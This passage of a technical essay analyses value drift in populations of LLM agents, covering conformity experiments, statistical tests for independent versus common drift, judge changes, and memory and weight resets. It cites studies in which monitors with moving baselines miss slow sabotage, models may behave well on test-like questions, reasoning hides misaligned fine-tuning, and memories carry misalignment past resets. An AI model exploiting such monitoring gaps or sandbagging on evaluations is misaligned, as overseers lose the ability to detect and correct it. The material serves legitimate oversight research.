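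These populations also agreed faster than Tanaka's theory predicts. Groups of up to 200 agents needed about as many rounds as groups of 24, whereas under neutral copying the number of rounds should grow in proportion to population size. The rewards probably explain the difference, because agents almost always kept their letter after a success and switched after a failure. In an extension of his model, Tanaka shows that if speakers choose their most likely name more often than their beliefs warrant, any lead grows by a fixed percentage each round, whatever the size of the population. Agents under pressure to match can therefore agree quickly in populations where chance alone would take thousands of rounds.

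The second set of experiments examined group size and used socially loaded words. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely each of four models was to choose either of two words for every possible state of a short memory, in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They then simulated populations by sampling from these probabilities, which allowed far larger groups than running the models directly.

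Interaction could strengthen a bias, create one or reverse it. Llama agents on their own preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The four models had almost the same individual tendencies for "her" and "his", yet Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama populations on "his". Larger groups were more predictable, as in Tanaka's model, but the group size at which one word always won ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Large Llama populations often remained split between "old" and "young", and between "less" and "more".

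If h in Tanaka's formula is a fixed preference, a larger population only makes that preference more decisive, so a reversal can't happen. The relevant h is the bias agents show once their memories contain other agents' choices. A tester could estimate this bias by giving a single agent a range of invented histories, as Flint and colleagues did.

### From names to opinions

Names spread easily by copying because a model has little reason to return to one it has abandoned. On political and moral questions, however, models lean towards particular answers, and this leaning competes with the influence of other agents. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) measured both forces in nine models, using 100 pairs of opposing positions. In each round, a randomly chosen agent saw a list of all the other agents' opinions and stated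 which of the two positions it supported. It had no memory of earlier rounds, and the list didn't include its own previous answer.

For almost all models and topics, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion fitted one curve:

P = ½[1 + tanh(β(L + g))].

L is the first opinion's lead, its share of the agents minus the other opinion's share. g is the model's own leaning, and β is the strength of conformity. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. When β is 1 and g is 0, agents follow a narrow majority roughly in proportion to its size, much like Tanaka's neutral agents. When β is above 1, they exaggerate the majority, and a population can become locked into the opinion its members would otherwise reject. At β = 2, for example, this can happen even if each agent would choose the preferred opinion up to 74% of the time when the others were evenly divided.

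More than 60% of the topics fell in the range where such a lock is possible with Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for the Gemini model tested and 30% for the ChatGPT model. When 50 Gemma agents started evenly split on whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex, they always moved towards self-identification. When 90% of them started out favouring biological sex, virtually every run ended with that opinion. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma agents returned to favouring renewable energy from any starting point.

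When the experimenters added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification to the 50 ordinary ones and later removed them, the ordinary agents kept the new opinion. They kept it because each continued to see the others' answers, although none of them remembered the added agents. When the topic was renewable energy, even 225 agents with a fixed opinion had no lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues call a locked population misaligned, but the term here means only that the population's opinion opposes the model's own leaning, which may or may not be right.

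### How firmly trained values hold

Forcing a choice between two opinions may exaggerate the effect of other agents, because the next agent reads a slight leaning as a full vote. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) instead had a language model score answers from 0 to 10, using ten yes-or-no questions they wrote for each of 56 values from a standard psychological survey. An agent read answers from five others before giving its own, and the experimenters pushed some of those five to an extreme. The agent's susceptibility is the slope of its score against the others' average. A slope of 0 means the others had no influence, and a slope of 1 means its score moved as much as their average.

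Averaged over the 56 values, the slope ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B. When the slope is below 1, shifts shrink as they pass from one group to the next. With a slope of 0.6, if a whole group shifts by 10 points from the model's usual position, the next group to read its answers shifts by 6 points, the one after by 3.6, and so on back to the usual position. Neutral names have no usual position, so nothing stops their mean from wandering.

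Slopes differ widely between values. With Qwen3-8B, Liu and colleagues followed three values with slopes of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28 through successive layers of five agents. The shift in the value with the highest slope persisted, while the shift in the one with the lowest faded almost at once. Values concerned with the welfare of others had the lowest average slope of the four broad groups, 0.45, and concern for public image was among the most susceptible. Where agents resist only weakly in a questionnaire, they may resist even less when working on a task. In a chain of agents that planned, drafted and revised a text, an instruction promoting either of two values was given only to the planner, and its effect carried through to the final version with almost no loss.

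Gemma 3 27B appears in both studies. It tends to return to its own position when it answers on a scale, but when it must pick a side, conformity can keep it on the side opposite its own leaning on most topics. The studies also used different questions and different numbers of other agents, so the answer format may not fully explain the difference. Decisions such as whether to refuse a request are closer to picking a side than to answering on a scale.

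### Values in simulated and real agent societies

A larger simulation is weaker evidence of common value drift than it first appears. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* created 1,238 personas from respondents to the World Values Survey and paired them at random for conversations on work, education and social policy. After each conversation, the agent stored a summary that included the conversation's estimated effect on the persona's values. By the strict criterion, only 1.9% of personas drifted with GPT-4o and 3.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, both lower than the rate for Gemma-4-E4B.

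Yet the population's values differed from the assigned ones in the same direction with all three models. In the assigned profiles, 10.3% of personas had both traditional values and "survival" values, which emphasise security over self-expression. By the end, the share was 18.4% with GPT-4o, 37.2% with Gemini and 39.2% with Gemma. The share with moderate values on both scales fell from 19.8% to between 6.6% and 13.0%.

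Interaction probably didn't cause most of this shift, because in their first two conversations more than half of the personas failed the strict test of matching their profile. The models' own leanings seem to have overridden the profiles from the start. Such a shared leaning could act as h does in Tanaka's formula, but the simulation doesn't show agents amplifying it.

The low rates of individual drift are also weak evidence of long-term stability, because personas had only about six conversations each. Under Tanaka's scaling with α = 0.2 and one sample per message, 1,238 agents would take around 31,000 rounds to reach agreement by chance, so even a population certain to converge eventually would look stable after six.

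Agents in an open setting may hardly learn from one another. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, when it had more than two million registered accounts. The average content of a day's posts soon stabilised, but individual posts remained varied, and agents barely adapted to comments, votes or the agents they interacted with. Li and colleagues analysed wording and topics, so values could have behaved differently, but they did show that contact alone is not enough for convergence. In a naming game, other agents' choices are almost the only information in the prompt, whereas an agent on Moltbook also has its own instructions and history.

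Results on arbitrary names thus carry over best to dispositions that training left weak, and to settings where agents see a clear majority or gain by matching it. They carry over worst to firmly trained values, at least while the training stays in place. The laboratory experiments all left the models' weights unchanged, so each agent kept its initial leaning and could return to it. If agents' weights were updated with what they learn from one another, that leaning could gradually change too. If every agent's leaning followed its recent behaviour, the population would have no fixed point to return to, and its values could drift as freely as the names do.

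## Telling independent drift from common drift

Independent and common drift affect a population's mean and spread differently, so an operator can look for both with one set of tests. The tests need a saved copy of the launch agent, a fixed list of questions and repeated measurements. Interpreting the results takes more care, because a new judge model or randomness in the answers can look like drift, and a badly chosen total score can hide real drift.

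### The procedure

At launch, the operator saves a frozen copy of the agent, including its weights, memory, instructions and settings. This copy does no work, so it cannot learn. The operator also fixes the test questions and dates, with the questions grouped by disposition.

On each date, the operator puts the same questions to a snapshot of every agent and to the frozen copy, with the same settings and on the same server. The server matters because Kaplan found that readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. The operator then subtracts the frozen copy's result from each agent's to get the agent's value score, which removes any disturbance that affects both equally. Finally, the operator calculates the mean and spread of the scores for each disposition and compares their growth with the four-term model's predictions. Between weeks 25 and 100,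 for example, independent noise doubles the spread and individual tendencies quadruple it. Over the same period, a common trend quadruples the mean's distance from zero and common shocks typically double it.

An operator can also distinguish noise from tendencies by checking whether the same agents keep moving in the same direction. Suppose 1,000 agents have weekly noise of size 0.5 and weekly tendencies of size 0.05. Over each half of a 100-week period, noise contributes a variance of 12.5 to their changes and tendencies contribute 6.25. Because the tendencies are the same in both halves, an agent's two changes have a correlation of 6.25/18.75, or about 0.33. With noise alone the correlation would be zero, and the difference is easy to detect with 1,000 agents. The operator needs two separate samples of answers at week 50, one to measure the change in each half. If both measurements used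 the same sample, an agent that scored too high by luck would appear to rise in the first half and fall in the second, which would lower the correlation.

Updating the baseline as the agents learn can reduce false alarms, but it can also hide slow drift. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tested this in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* with five agents that learned answers from one another. Some of the correct answers changed over time. A monitor with limits fixed early in the run kept raising alarms as the agents learned normally. A second monitor, with limits based on the latest 200 steps, avoided most of these alarms, but its limits also adjusted to slow sabotage. This second monitor caught one agent switching to a useless stock reply over 10 steps, but mostly missed the same switch when it took 800 steps, although the other agents' accuracy suffered.

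Helm and colleagues conjecture that this trade-off applies to every monitor. For value drift, a fixed baseline is safer, because a moving baseline would absorb a slow common trend. Operators can reduce the false alarms by leaving out questions whose answers depend on recent facts.

### How long a trend takes to show

With a common trend m and independent noise of size σ, the mean of N agents moves by mt in t weeks, give or take σ√(t/N). The trend reaches two standard errors when mt = 2σ√(t/N), which gives

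t = 4σ²/(Nm²).

In the running example, where σ is 0.5 and m is 0.05, the trend takes 400 weeks to reach two standard errors with one agent and 0.4 weeks, or about three days, with 1,000. At that point, the measured mean has only an even chance of exceeding two standard errors, because noise is as likely to lower it as to raise it. For an 80% chance, the trend must reach about 2.8 standard errors, which takes about twice as long.

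These times don't account for measurement error. Suppose the launch score is known precisely, but randomness in the answers gives each agent's score a standard error of 4 points. The time then rises from 400 to about 456 weeks for one agent, and from three days to about five weeks for 1,000. Adding agents also doesn't make up for having few questions. Some questions reveal more drift than others, so 1,000 agents answering the same 30 questions give a precise result for those questions but not necessarily for the disposition being measured.

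Common shocks are a more serious obstacle. With shocks of size s, the time becomes

t = 4(s² + σ²/N)/m².

Adding agents reduces only the noise term. The table shows how many weeks a trend of 0.05 takes to reach two standard errors.

| Agents | No shocks | Shocks of size 0.05 | Shocks of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 404 | 800 |
| 10 | 40 | 44 | 440 |
| 100 | 4 | 8 | 404 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 400 |

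With 1,000 agents, shared shocks a tenth as large as each agent's own noise make the trend take 11 times as long to detect as it would without the shocks. If the shocks are as large as the noise, the trend can be detected only twice as fast with 1,000 agents as with one.

A tester who overlooks shocks can become far too confident that the mean has a trend. After one week, 1,000 agents have a spread of 0.5. Dividing by √1,000 suggests that the mean has a standard error of 0.016, so a single shock of 0.5 would put it about 30 standard errors from zero. That would be overwhelming evidence that the agents moved together that week, but not that they will keep moving. To separate a trend from shocks, the tester has to estimate the standard error from how much the mean's weekly changes vary. Records of updates and other common interventions help, because the tester can examine those weeks separately.

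### Drift diversity

The mean and spread describe one disposition at a time. A measure from federated learning can summarise changes in many quantities at once. In federated learning, many devices train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. Li, Schmidt and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Variance Reduction improves Non-Convex Federated learning on heterogeneous data*, define drift diversity as the sum of the squared lengths of the individual changes, divided by the squared length of their sum:

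(|d₁|² + … + |d_N|²) / |d₁ + … + d_N|².

Here dᵢ lists all the changes in agent i. If all N agents change identically by d, the numerator is N|d|² and the denominator is N²|d|², so drift diversity is 1/N. If the changes are unrelated, the products between different agents' changes roughly cancel in the denominator, so the ratio is about 1. If the agents move in opposite directions, the ratio can be much larger.

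In the five-agent example, the month 4 scores of the population that rises together add up to 40, and their squares add up to 324. Drift diversity is therefore 324/40², or 0.20, almost exactly 1/5. For the population that fans out, drift diversity is 85/25, or 3.4, at month 4, but it is undefined at month 1 because the five scores add up to zero. The ratio is erratic for a single score and works better for long lists of changes, where chance cancellation matters less.

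Drift diversity is also very sensitive to common drift in large populations. If 1% of the average squared change is common to 1,000 agents, drift diversity is about 0.09, much closer to its minimum of 0.001 than to 1, even though each agent's change is almost entirely its own. Like the co-movement cosine, it shows whether agents moved in the same direction but doesn't distinguish a trend from a shock.

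Li, Schmidt and colleagues measured how each layer of an image classifier changed on different devices during a round of training. When the devices had different kinds of data, the changes varied much more between devices in the final layers than in the early layers. An average over the whole network would have hidden this difference. For the same reason, an operator should calculate drift diversity separately for each group of dispositions.

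### When the judge changes

Testers often use a language model to judge agents' answers. If the judge changes, every agent's score can move on the same day, as it would after a common shock. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, and most average scores rose by the equivalent of 2 to 7 points out of 100. The trend in the running example would take 40 to 140 weeks to produce a change of that size.

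To detect such changes, Li had the current judge repeatedly score a fixed set of items that people had already rated. The items never change, so a systematic change in their scores must come from the judge. With 200 items and frequent checks, this method identified the switch in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 items and less frequent checks, it identified the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

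Operators can get similar protection by storing the launch agent's answers, which makes three comparisons possible.

| What the current judge scores | What could change the average score |
|---|---|
| Stored answers from launch | the judge |
| New answers from the frozen copy | the judge, the server or the settings |
| New answers from the live agents | any of these, or the agents themselves |

Subtracting the frozen copy's score removes a change in the judge only if the change affects all answers equally. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a judge gave 93% of research proposals the same score after an update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2. Such a judge could make agents that had drifted far apart all appear to match the frozen copy again.

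Past updates to a judge don't reliably predict how the next one will change its severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five version changes in LLM judges that score student essays and found that the shifts in severity varied in direction and size, even within one model family. The safest policy is to keep the old judge. If its provider withdraws it, the operator can have the new judge rescore every stored answer, so that a single judge has scored the whole series.

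*PromptOps* (2026) describes how even an unchanged judge can stop agreeing with people as users bring it new kinds of cases. Asking the agents the same questions on every test date reduces this risk, which would remain if the judge scored their everyday work.

### Noise that looks like spread

Setting a model's sampling temperature to zero doesn't always remove the randomness in its answers. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated identical prompts at this setting, where a model should always choose its most likely next token. The number of distinct answers was still about 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every answer was different. Many of these differences could be harmless changes of wording, but on some questions a model will also switch between refusing and complying.

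This randomness can hide how the true spread grows. Suppose it gives each agent's score a standard deviation of 4. If independent noise doubled the true spread from 2.5 at week 25 to 5 at week 100, the measured spread would rise by only about a third, from 4.7 to 6.4. If individual tendencies increased the true spread from 1.25 to 5 over the same period, the measured spread would rise from 4.2 to 6.4. The two kinds of drift would therefore look much more alike than they are.

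The operator can correct for randomness in the agents' answers by testing the frozen copy many times. The variance of its scores estimates how much variance the randomness adds, and the operator subtracts this estimate from the population's measured variance before comparing dates. This works only if the live agents' answers are about as random as the frozen copy's, which the operator can check by testing each live agent twice.

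Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. When there is no trend, a single test at two standard errors has about a 5% chance of finding one. Over 100 weekly checks of the accumulated mean, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about a third. Li found that a common method, which repeats a test on recent data after every new observation, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in the other.

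A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. Raising it from two to three standard errors, for example, makes the detection times in the table 2.25 times as long. In Li's alternative, the tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, with each new observation, bets part of it that something has changed, at odds that would be fair if nothing had. If nothing has changed, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester looks, so raising an alarm at 20 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% over the whole period.

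### Kaplan's calibrated instrument

Kaplan's instrument, published in October 2026, shows how precise such measurements can be. It used 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether a model would take more resources than its task required, and 30 about accepting oversight. Each question had six wordings. Another language model classified the answers to these questions and to the 35 HarmBench requests.

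For the null test, Kaplan sampled every version of each model twice. The two samples typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest, but the differences went in both directions and averaged only 0.6. The 95% intervals excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance. The classifier accounted for 2–16% of the variability in the comparisons, and most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models. Adding questions therefore improved precision more than a better classifier would have. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions.

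To test the instrument's sensitivity, Kaplan used models fine-tuned on 6,000 medical answers, a known share of them harmful. The smallest shift in self-interest that 30 questions could reliably detect was about 3 points when a model started near the top of the scale, and 6.5 to 11 points otherwise. With the 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points.

Much of the drift would not have shown in an overall score. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, the total fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the score for self-interest fell by about 18. When Kaplan retested self-interest with new questions, it fell by 12 points, so the first estimate was probably too high, but the effect was real. A total can hide even more drift if some dispositions rise while others fall.

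The table shows the amount of drift that reasoning hid in Qwen3.5-9B. Each figure is the change in the percentage of acceptable answers on self-interest, compared with a version trained only on correct medical advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

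In a separate experiment at 75% harmful, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the shift from 21 points to 5. The written reasoning was about as acceptable as the answers, so the model did not seem to be reaching a bad conclusion and then hiding it. The ceiling effect explains part of the gap between the two rows, but it can't explain a fall of 30 points.

This could mislead an operator who shortens reasoning across a whole population to save money. Shifts that had built up over months would all appear on the day of the change. They would look like a common shock if the agents had drifted together, or like a sudden increase in spread if they had drifted apart. Testing with reasoning both on and off from the start avoids this mistake.

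Measured drift also depends on the choice of reference. With reasoning off, training on correct advice alone lowered Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests by 31 percentage points relative to the unmodified model. Kaplan's comparison excludes this drop to isolate the effect of the harmful answers, but an operator measuring drift since launch has to include it.

We can't tell from two small models how well reasoning hides drift in larger ones. The questions also looked like tests (two AI judges rated the resemblance about 6 out of 7), so a model might have deliberately behaved well on them. Kaplan found no less drift on the more test-like questions but couldn't rule this out.

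### Cutting a channel

When agents drift together, measurements alone can't show which channel is responsible, or whether there is one. *Memory in biological Lévy walks from the dynamic-entropy formalism* (2026), a study of biological movement, shows that a shared outside influence can make individuals move together even if they never interact. Agents with the same starting model and learning rule could also drift together without interacting.

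An experiment can separate these explanations. Suppose an operator suspects that a shared memory store is causing a common trend among 1,000 agents. The operator picks 100 at random and gives each a private copy of the current store, while the other 900 continue to share. This removes the sharing but keeps the same commands and instructions, as in the private-store control of Abrahamsson and colleagues. If the shared store causes the trend, the mean of the 100 should stop moving while the mean of the 900 continues. If both means keep moving together, something else is causing the trend.

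The operator has to compare changes that occur after the cut, because the private copies still contain everything the agents have already shared. An old entry may keep pushing the 100 agents in the same direction for some time. The operator can test for this with another group whose private stores start empty, although those agents may do their work less well.

Comparing the two groups solves much of the problem with common shocks. Shocks from other sources affect both groups and cancel in the difference between their means. Using the running example's constants, and assuming perfect measurement and a store that carries the whole trend, the difference reaches two standard errors after

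4σ²(1/100 + 1/900)/m² = 4.4 weeks.

Without a comparison group, that would take 400 weeks with shocks of size 0.5. Comparing the groups doesn't cancel shocks that arrive through the store itself, so a difference between them shows that the store carries common drift, but not whether that drift is a trend.

The agents that lose a channel must keep doing similar work. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) show why in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. They gave eight copies of a Qwen model different briefs on how to divide a budget and had them talk in pairs for 30 rounds. Before and after the 30 rounds, each copy answered a personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. They measured drift as the sum of the absolute changes in five personality traits.

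| Condition | Drift, community grants | Drift, workforce budget |
|---|---|---|
| Brief only, no activity | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Brief and private writing | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Brief and conversation | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Copies that talked to each other drifted more than inactive copies, by about 0.92 in the grants scenario and 0.91 in the other. But copies that wrote privately, with the same number of model calls, showed at least three quarters of that increase, and the remaining differences of 0.23 and 0.20 could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a period of activity changed the agents' answers, but weak evidence that talking to others mattered.

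Adding up absolute changes also hides their direction, so an operator should compare signed value scores. Drift increased by almost the same amount in both scenarios, but extraversion and neuroticism rose in the grants scenario, while agreeableness and openness fell in the other.

Zheng and colleagues count each group of interacting agents as one observation, because its members influence one another. The same rule applies to a channel test. If the 100 agents lost the main store but shared a new one, they could influence one another through it and drift together for reasons unrelated to the main store. The operator would then have one observation instead of 100. Giving each agent a private store avoids this, provided the agents cannot influence one another in other ways.

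Once a test points to the shared memory, the operator can look for the entry responsible. *DriftGuard* (2026) compares paired runs of an agent to estimate how a stored memory affects the agent's next action and the later consequences for security and the task.

### What the launch baseline leaves open

These tests don't show whether the launch values were right, because subtracting the frozen copy's score removes any fault the copy shares with the live agents. To find such faults, people have to specify which requests an agent should refuse and compare both the frozen copy and the live agents with that standard.

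## Periodic resets

The frozen launch copy that testers use as a baseline can also replace an agent that has drifted. Restoring it brings back any faults the agent had at launch and discards anything useful the agent has learned since.

### Full resets in the four-term model

If a firm returns every agent to its launch state every T weeks, erasing everything it has learned, no agent accumulates more than T weeks of changes. Just before a reset, independent noise has produced a spread of σ√T and the common trend has moved the mean by mT. The table uses the constants from the running example and includes only one term at a time.

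| Term | Typical distance from launch at week 100, no resets | Just before each reset, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 5 | 1.58 |
| Common shocks | 5 | 1.58 |
| Common trend | 5 | 0.5 |
| Individual tendencies | 5 | 0.5 |

Resets reduce the drift from steady pushes tenfold but the drift from random changes only about threefold, because random changes would have partly cancelled out over the 100 weeks anyway. With both kinds of drift combined, the danger line at +10 is six standard deviations above the mean even just before a reset, so practically no agent crosses it.

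After every reset, the mean climbs from 0 to 0.5 again for as long as the cause of the drift remains. Removing the drift permanently requires both a reset and a correction of the cause, because correcting a faulty rating rule alone does not reverse the drift that has already occurred.

### What survives a reset

An agent keeps its state in several places, and resetting one of them leaves the rest as they were.

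| What the operator restores | What this removes | What can bring the drift back |
|---|---|---|
| Context | the current conversation | notes the agent saved from it |
| Private memory | the agent's own stored lessons | the shared store, altered weights, the same user |
| Weights | the effects of later training | old memories, the same training signal |
| Shared store | lessons that every attached agent could read | copies and summaries in private memories |
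| Reward signal | the pressure on future learning | lessons learned under the old signal |

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested what happens when an operator restores one of these places but not the next. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini and started with a written self-description that included instructions to reason carefully and admit uncertainty. Tallam rewrote this description to favour quick, decisive answers, let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed, and then restored the original description but kept the memories. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the agent showed the decisive style in its answers to five high-stakes tasks, such as approving a vendor contract. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 under the new description and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the shift remained.

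While the new description was in effect, the score was 7.0 with or without the memories, so a test at that point would have made the memories look harmless. The experiment shows that a shift can outlast a reset, but with five tasks and one family of models, it does not show how much of a shift usually remains.

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studies a memory store that an agent writes for itself and concludes that it can become contaminated without an adversary. Contamination can also last. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), a goal left in persistent memory could still shape behaviour after ten unrelated sessions, though not in every model and scenario.

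Deleting the original entry may not be enough either. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that an error in a fixed collection affects only the lookups that retrieve it, whereas errors accumulate in a memory that the agent keeps rewriting. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a rollback should therefore cover everything derived from the faulty item, including summaries, cached text, merged checkpoints and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Operators can repair only the derived items they find, and recording which entries each summary drew on would make these items much easier to find.

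A reset also does not undo what an agent has already done. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) proposes a procedure for handling payments, deletions and changed settings. It traces an agent's actions back to the point where the drift began, lists the changes made since then, and checks which ones another command can reverse. If necessary, it hands the case to a person. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's working environment together with its context, but keeps a memory of the abandoned attempts so that the agent can learn from them. That memory is another place where value drift could survive a reset.

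### When agents relearn from the shared store

Suppose the common trend comes entirely from biased lessons accumulating in a shared store. The firm resets its 1,000 agents every 10 weeks but keeps the store because most of it is useful, and the agents soon read it again. Each reset clears their private noise, so the spread never exceeds 1.58. But the mean follows the contents of the store and reaches +5 by week 100, as it would have without resets.

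| Week | Population mean | Agents over +10, no resets | Agents over +10, resets but store kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 159 | 1 |
| 150 | 7.5 | 342 | 57 |
| 200 | 10 | 500 | 500 |
| 250 | 12.5 | 624 | 943 |

For the first 200 weeks, the resets keep most agents under the line by holding them close to the mean. Once the mean crosses the line, almost every agent crosses with it. By week 250 there are 319 more agents over the line than there would have been without resets. The resets also remove much of the early warning, because stray agents no longer cross long before the rest.

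The eight models that drifted together show the same pattern in writing style. Every generation restarted from its original weights, but the models' common pool of text carried the changes forward. In a real firm, the store may carry only a fraction f of the trend, and the mean just before a reset at week t is then f·m·t + (1 − f)·m·T. If half of the trend comes through the store, the mean at week 100 is 2.75 points, and 2.5 of those come through the store, which the resets don't clear.

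Testers can easily miss this. If they examine an agent after its reset but before reconnecting it to the store, it will score zero. They have to test it again with the store attached, using questions that make it retrieve the relevant entries.

Rolling back the store as well would solve the problem in principle, but Ding and colleagues list the lack of distributed rollback as an open problem for shared memory. They single out 27 of the 435 works in their survey and find that none reports how often recovery from corruption succeeds, how much state it loses or what resources it requires.

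### Restoring a snapshot or telling the agent to forget

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on memory rollback. Its system saves a snapshot of the agent's whole memory every time the agent writes to it. The researchers gave an agent a long series of conversations, told it to return to an earlier point, and then asked questions that it should answer as if the later conversations had never happened. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on two benchmarks. F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one.

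| Method | LoCoMo, F1 (%) | MemoryAgentBench, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to go back, memory unchanged | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Same instruction, with the full history in context | 19.3 | 21.3 |
| Search for relevant old entries, no snapshot | 28.9 | 35.5 |
| Restored snapshot | 36.1 | 53.8 |

The result in the first row is so low that the agent may have lacked the facts it needed, as well as failing to ignore later ones. The second row is a fairer comparison because the agent was given all the text, and restoring the snapshot still did much better. The methods ranked in the same order with two other small models. This is consistent with Shao and colleagues' finding that telling an agent to treat its memories as mere references reversed only about a quarter of a fall in refusals.

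Choosing the right snapshot is harder than restoring it. When a user described the version they wanted, the system's first choice was correct only 20.5% of the time on LoCoMo, and the correct version was among its top five 38.9% of the time. An operator who resets by date or version number avoids this search. Su and colleagues tested whether agents' answers were consistent with old facts, but did not measure values. A disposition expressed in the tone of hundreds of entries might be harder to remove than a fact, or it might be easier if the snapshot predates all of those entries.

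Operators can also delete selectively. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents spent 30 hours in a world of blocks and kept notes on what they learned. The experimenters searched one agent's notes and erased every mention of shattering a rock to make more blocks. The average number of towers it built fell from six to two, while its scores on three other goals did not change. Targeted deletion can remove one piece of learning and leave the rest, provided someone can recognise it in the text. A note such as "Users dislike confirmation questions" is easy to search for, but a habit that the agent infers from fifty successful jobs may not be written down in any single sentence.

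*DriftGuard* repairs memories instead of deleting them. A scoring model estimates the risk of each retrieved memory, and GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites those above a threshold before the agent acts. The experimenters chose a separate threshold for each of three benchmarks, ranging from 0.033 to 0.093, so a threshold that suits one kind of work may miss risky memories in another. If a single model repaired the memories of a thousand agents, any bias in its rewriting would reach all of them.

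### Partial resets

A partial reset removes a fraction λ of each agent's displacement. An operator might try to do this by moving an agent's weights part of the way back to their launch values or by deleting some of its memories.

Let x be the common offset just before a reset. The reset leaves (1 − λ)x, and the trend adds mT before the next one. The offset stops growing when

x = (1 − λ)x + mT, which gives x = mT/λ.

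For noise, the reset multiplies each agent's deviation by (1 − λ) and therefore the variance V by (1 − λ)². The next T weeks add σ²T, so the variance settles where

V = (1 − λ)²V + σ²T, which gives V = σ²T/(1 − (1 − λ)²).

With resets every 10 weeks, the running example gives these levels.

| Fraction removed, λ | Common offset just before a reset | Spread just before a reset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.58 |
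| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.83 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.39 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 3.63 |

Weak resets control noise much better than they control a trend. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the offset by 10 but the spread by only 2.3.

Half resets every 10 weeks reach the same peak offset, 1.0, as full resets every 20 weeks, but their average offset is higher, at 0.75 instead of 0.5. They also preserve more learning. If useful learning accumulates as steadily as the trend and each reset removes the same fraction of both, half resets always leave the agent with between 10 and 20 weeks' worth of learning, while a full reset takes it back to nothing. A partial reset can't keep a larger share of the learning than of the drift unless the operator chooses what to remove.

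The formulas assume that removing half of what an agent has stored removes half of its shift. That assumption may be badly wrong for memory, because Dabas and colleagues found that a small share of biased memories could cause nearly the full effect. Resets that delete a random half of the entries might then change almost nothing until the last biased one is gone. The formulas also assume that the push stays constant. If an agent's shift doubles between resets because its habits reinforce themselves, removing half only returns it to where it stood after the previous reset, and any further push accumulates without limit.

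### A stable level can still be a displaced one

Some drift may stop without any reset. Dongre and colleagues model a conversation in which D(t) is the distance at turn t between a model's predictions and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t).

Here g is a systematic change that depends on the current distance, η is bounded noise and δ is the effect of a correction, such as a reminder of the original goal. If g lowers the distance when it is high and raises it when it is low, the distance settles around an equilibrium where the average change is zero.

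In one task, models repeatedly rewrote a passage as three formal bullet points while new instructions urged them to be more conversational and add anecdotes. In another, they played customers of shops and airlines. The distances fluctuated but did not keep growing. In the customer task, two reminders of the customer's goal lowered the average distance by 6–12%, and an AI judge's rating of how well the models kept to their role and goal rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. In the rewriting task, with reminders, the estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

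The evidence for a restoring force is weaker than it looks. Dongre and colleagues infer one because the distance tended to fall after high values, with fitted slopes of about −1 or steeper. But independent fluctuations around a fixed level also give a slope of −1, since an unusually high value is usually followed by a lower one. The rewriting task lasted only eight turns, so these results are little evidence of what would hold an agent's values in place for months. The distances also include any difference between each model and GPT-4.1 on the first turn.

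Even a real restoring force would not bring an agent back to its score at launch. Suppose something undoes 1% of an agent's displacement every week while the common trend adds 0.05 points. The two effects balance when the agent is 5 points above its launch score, and it stays there. An operator who saw the score stop moving might wrongly conclude that the agent was back to normal. A reminder resembles a partial reset of the context because it restates the goal but leaves the competing conversation in place.

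### How often to reset

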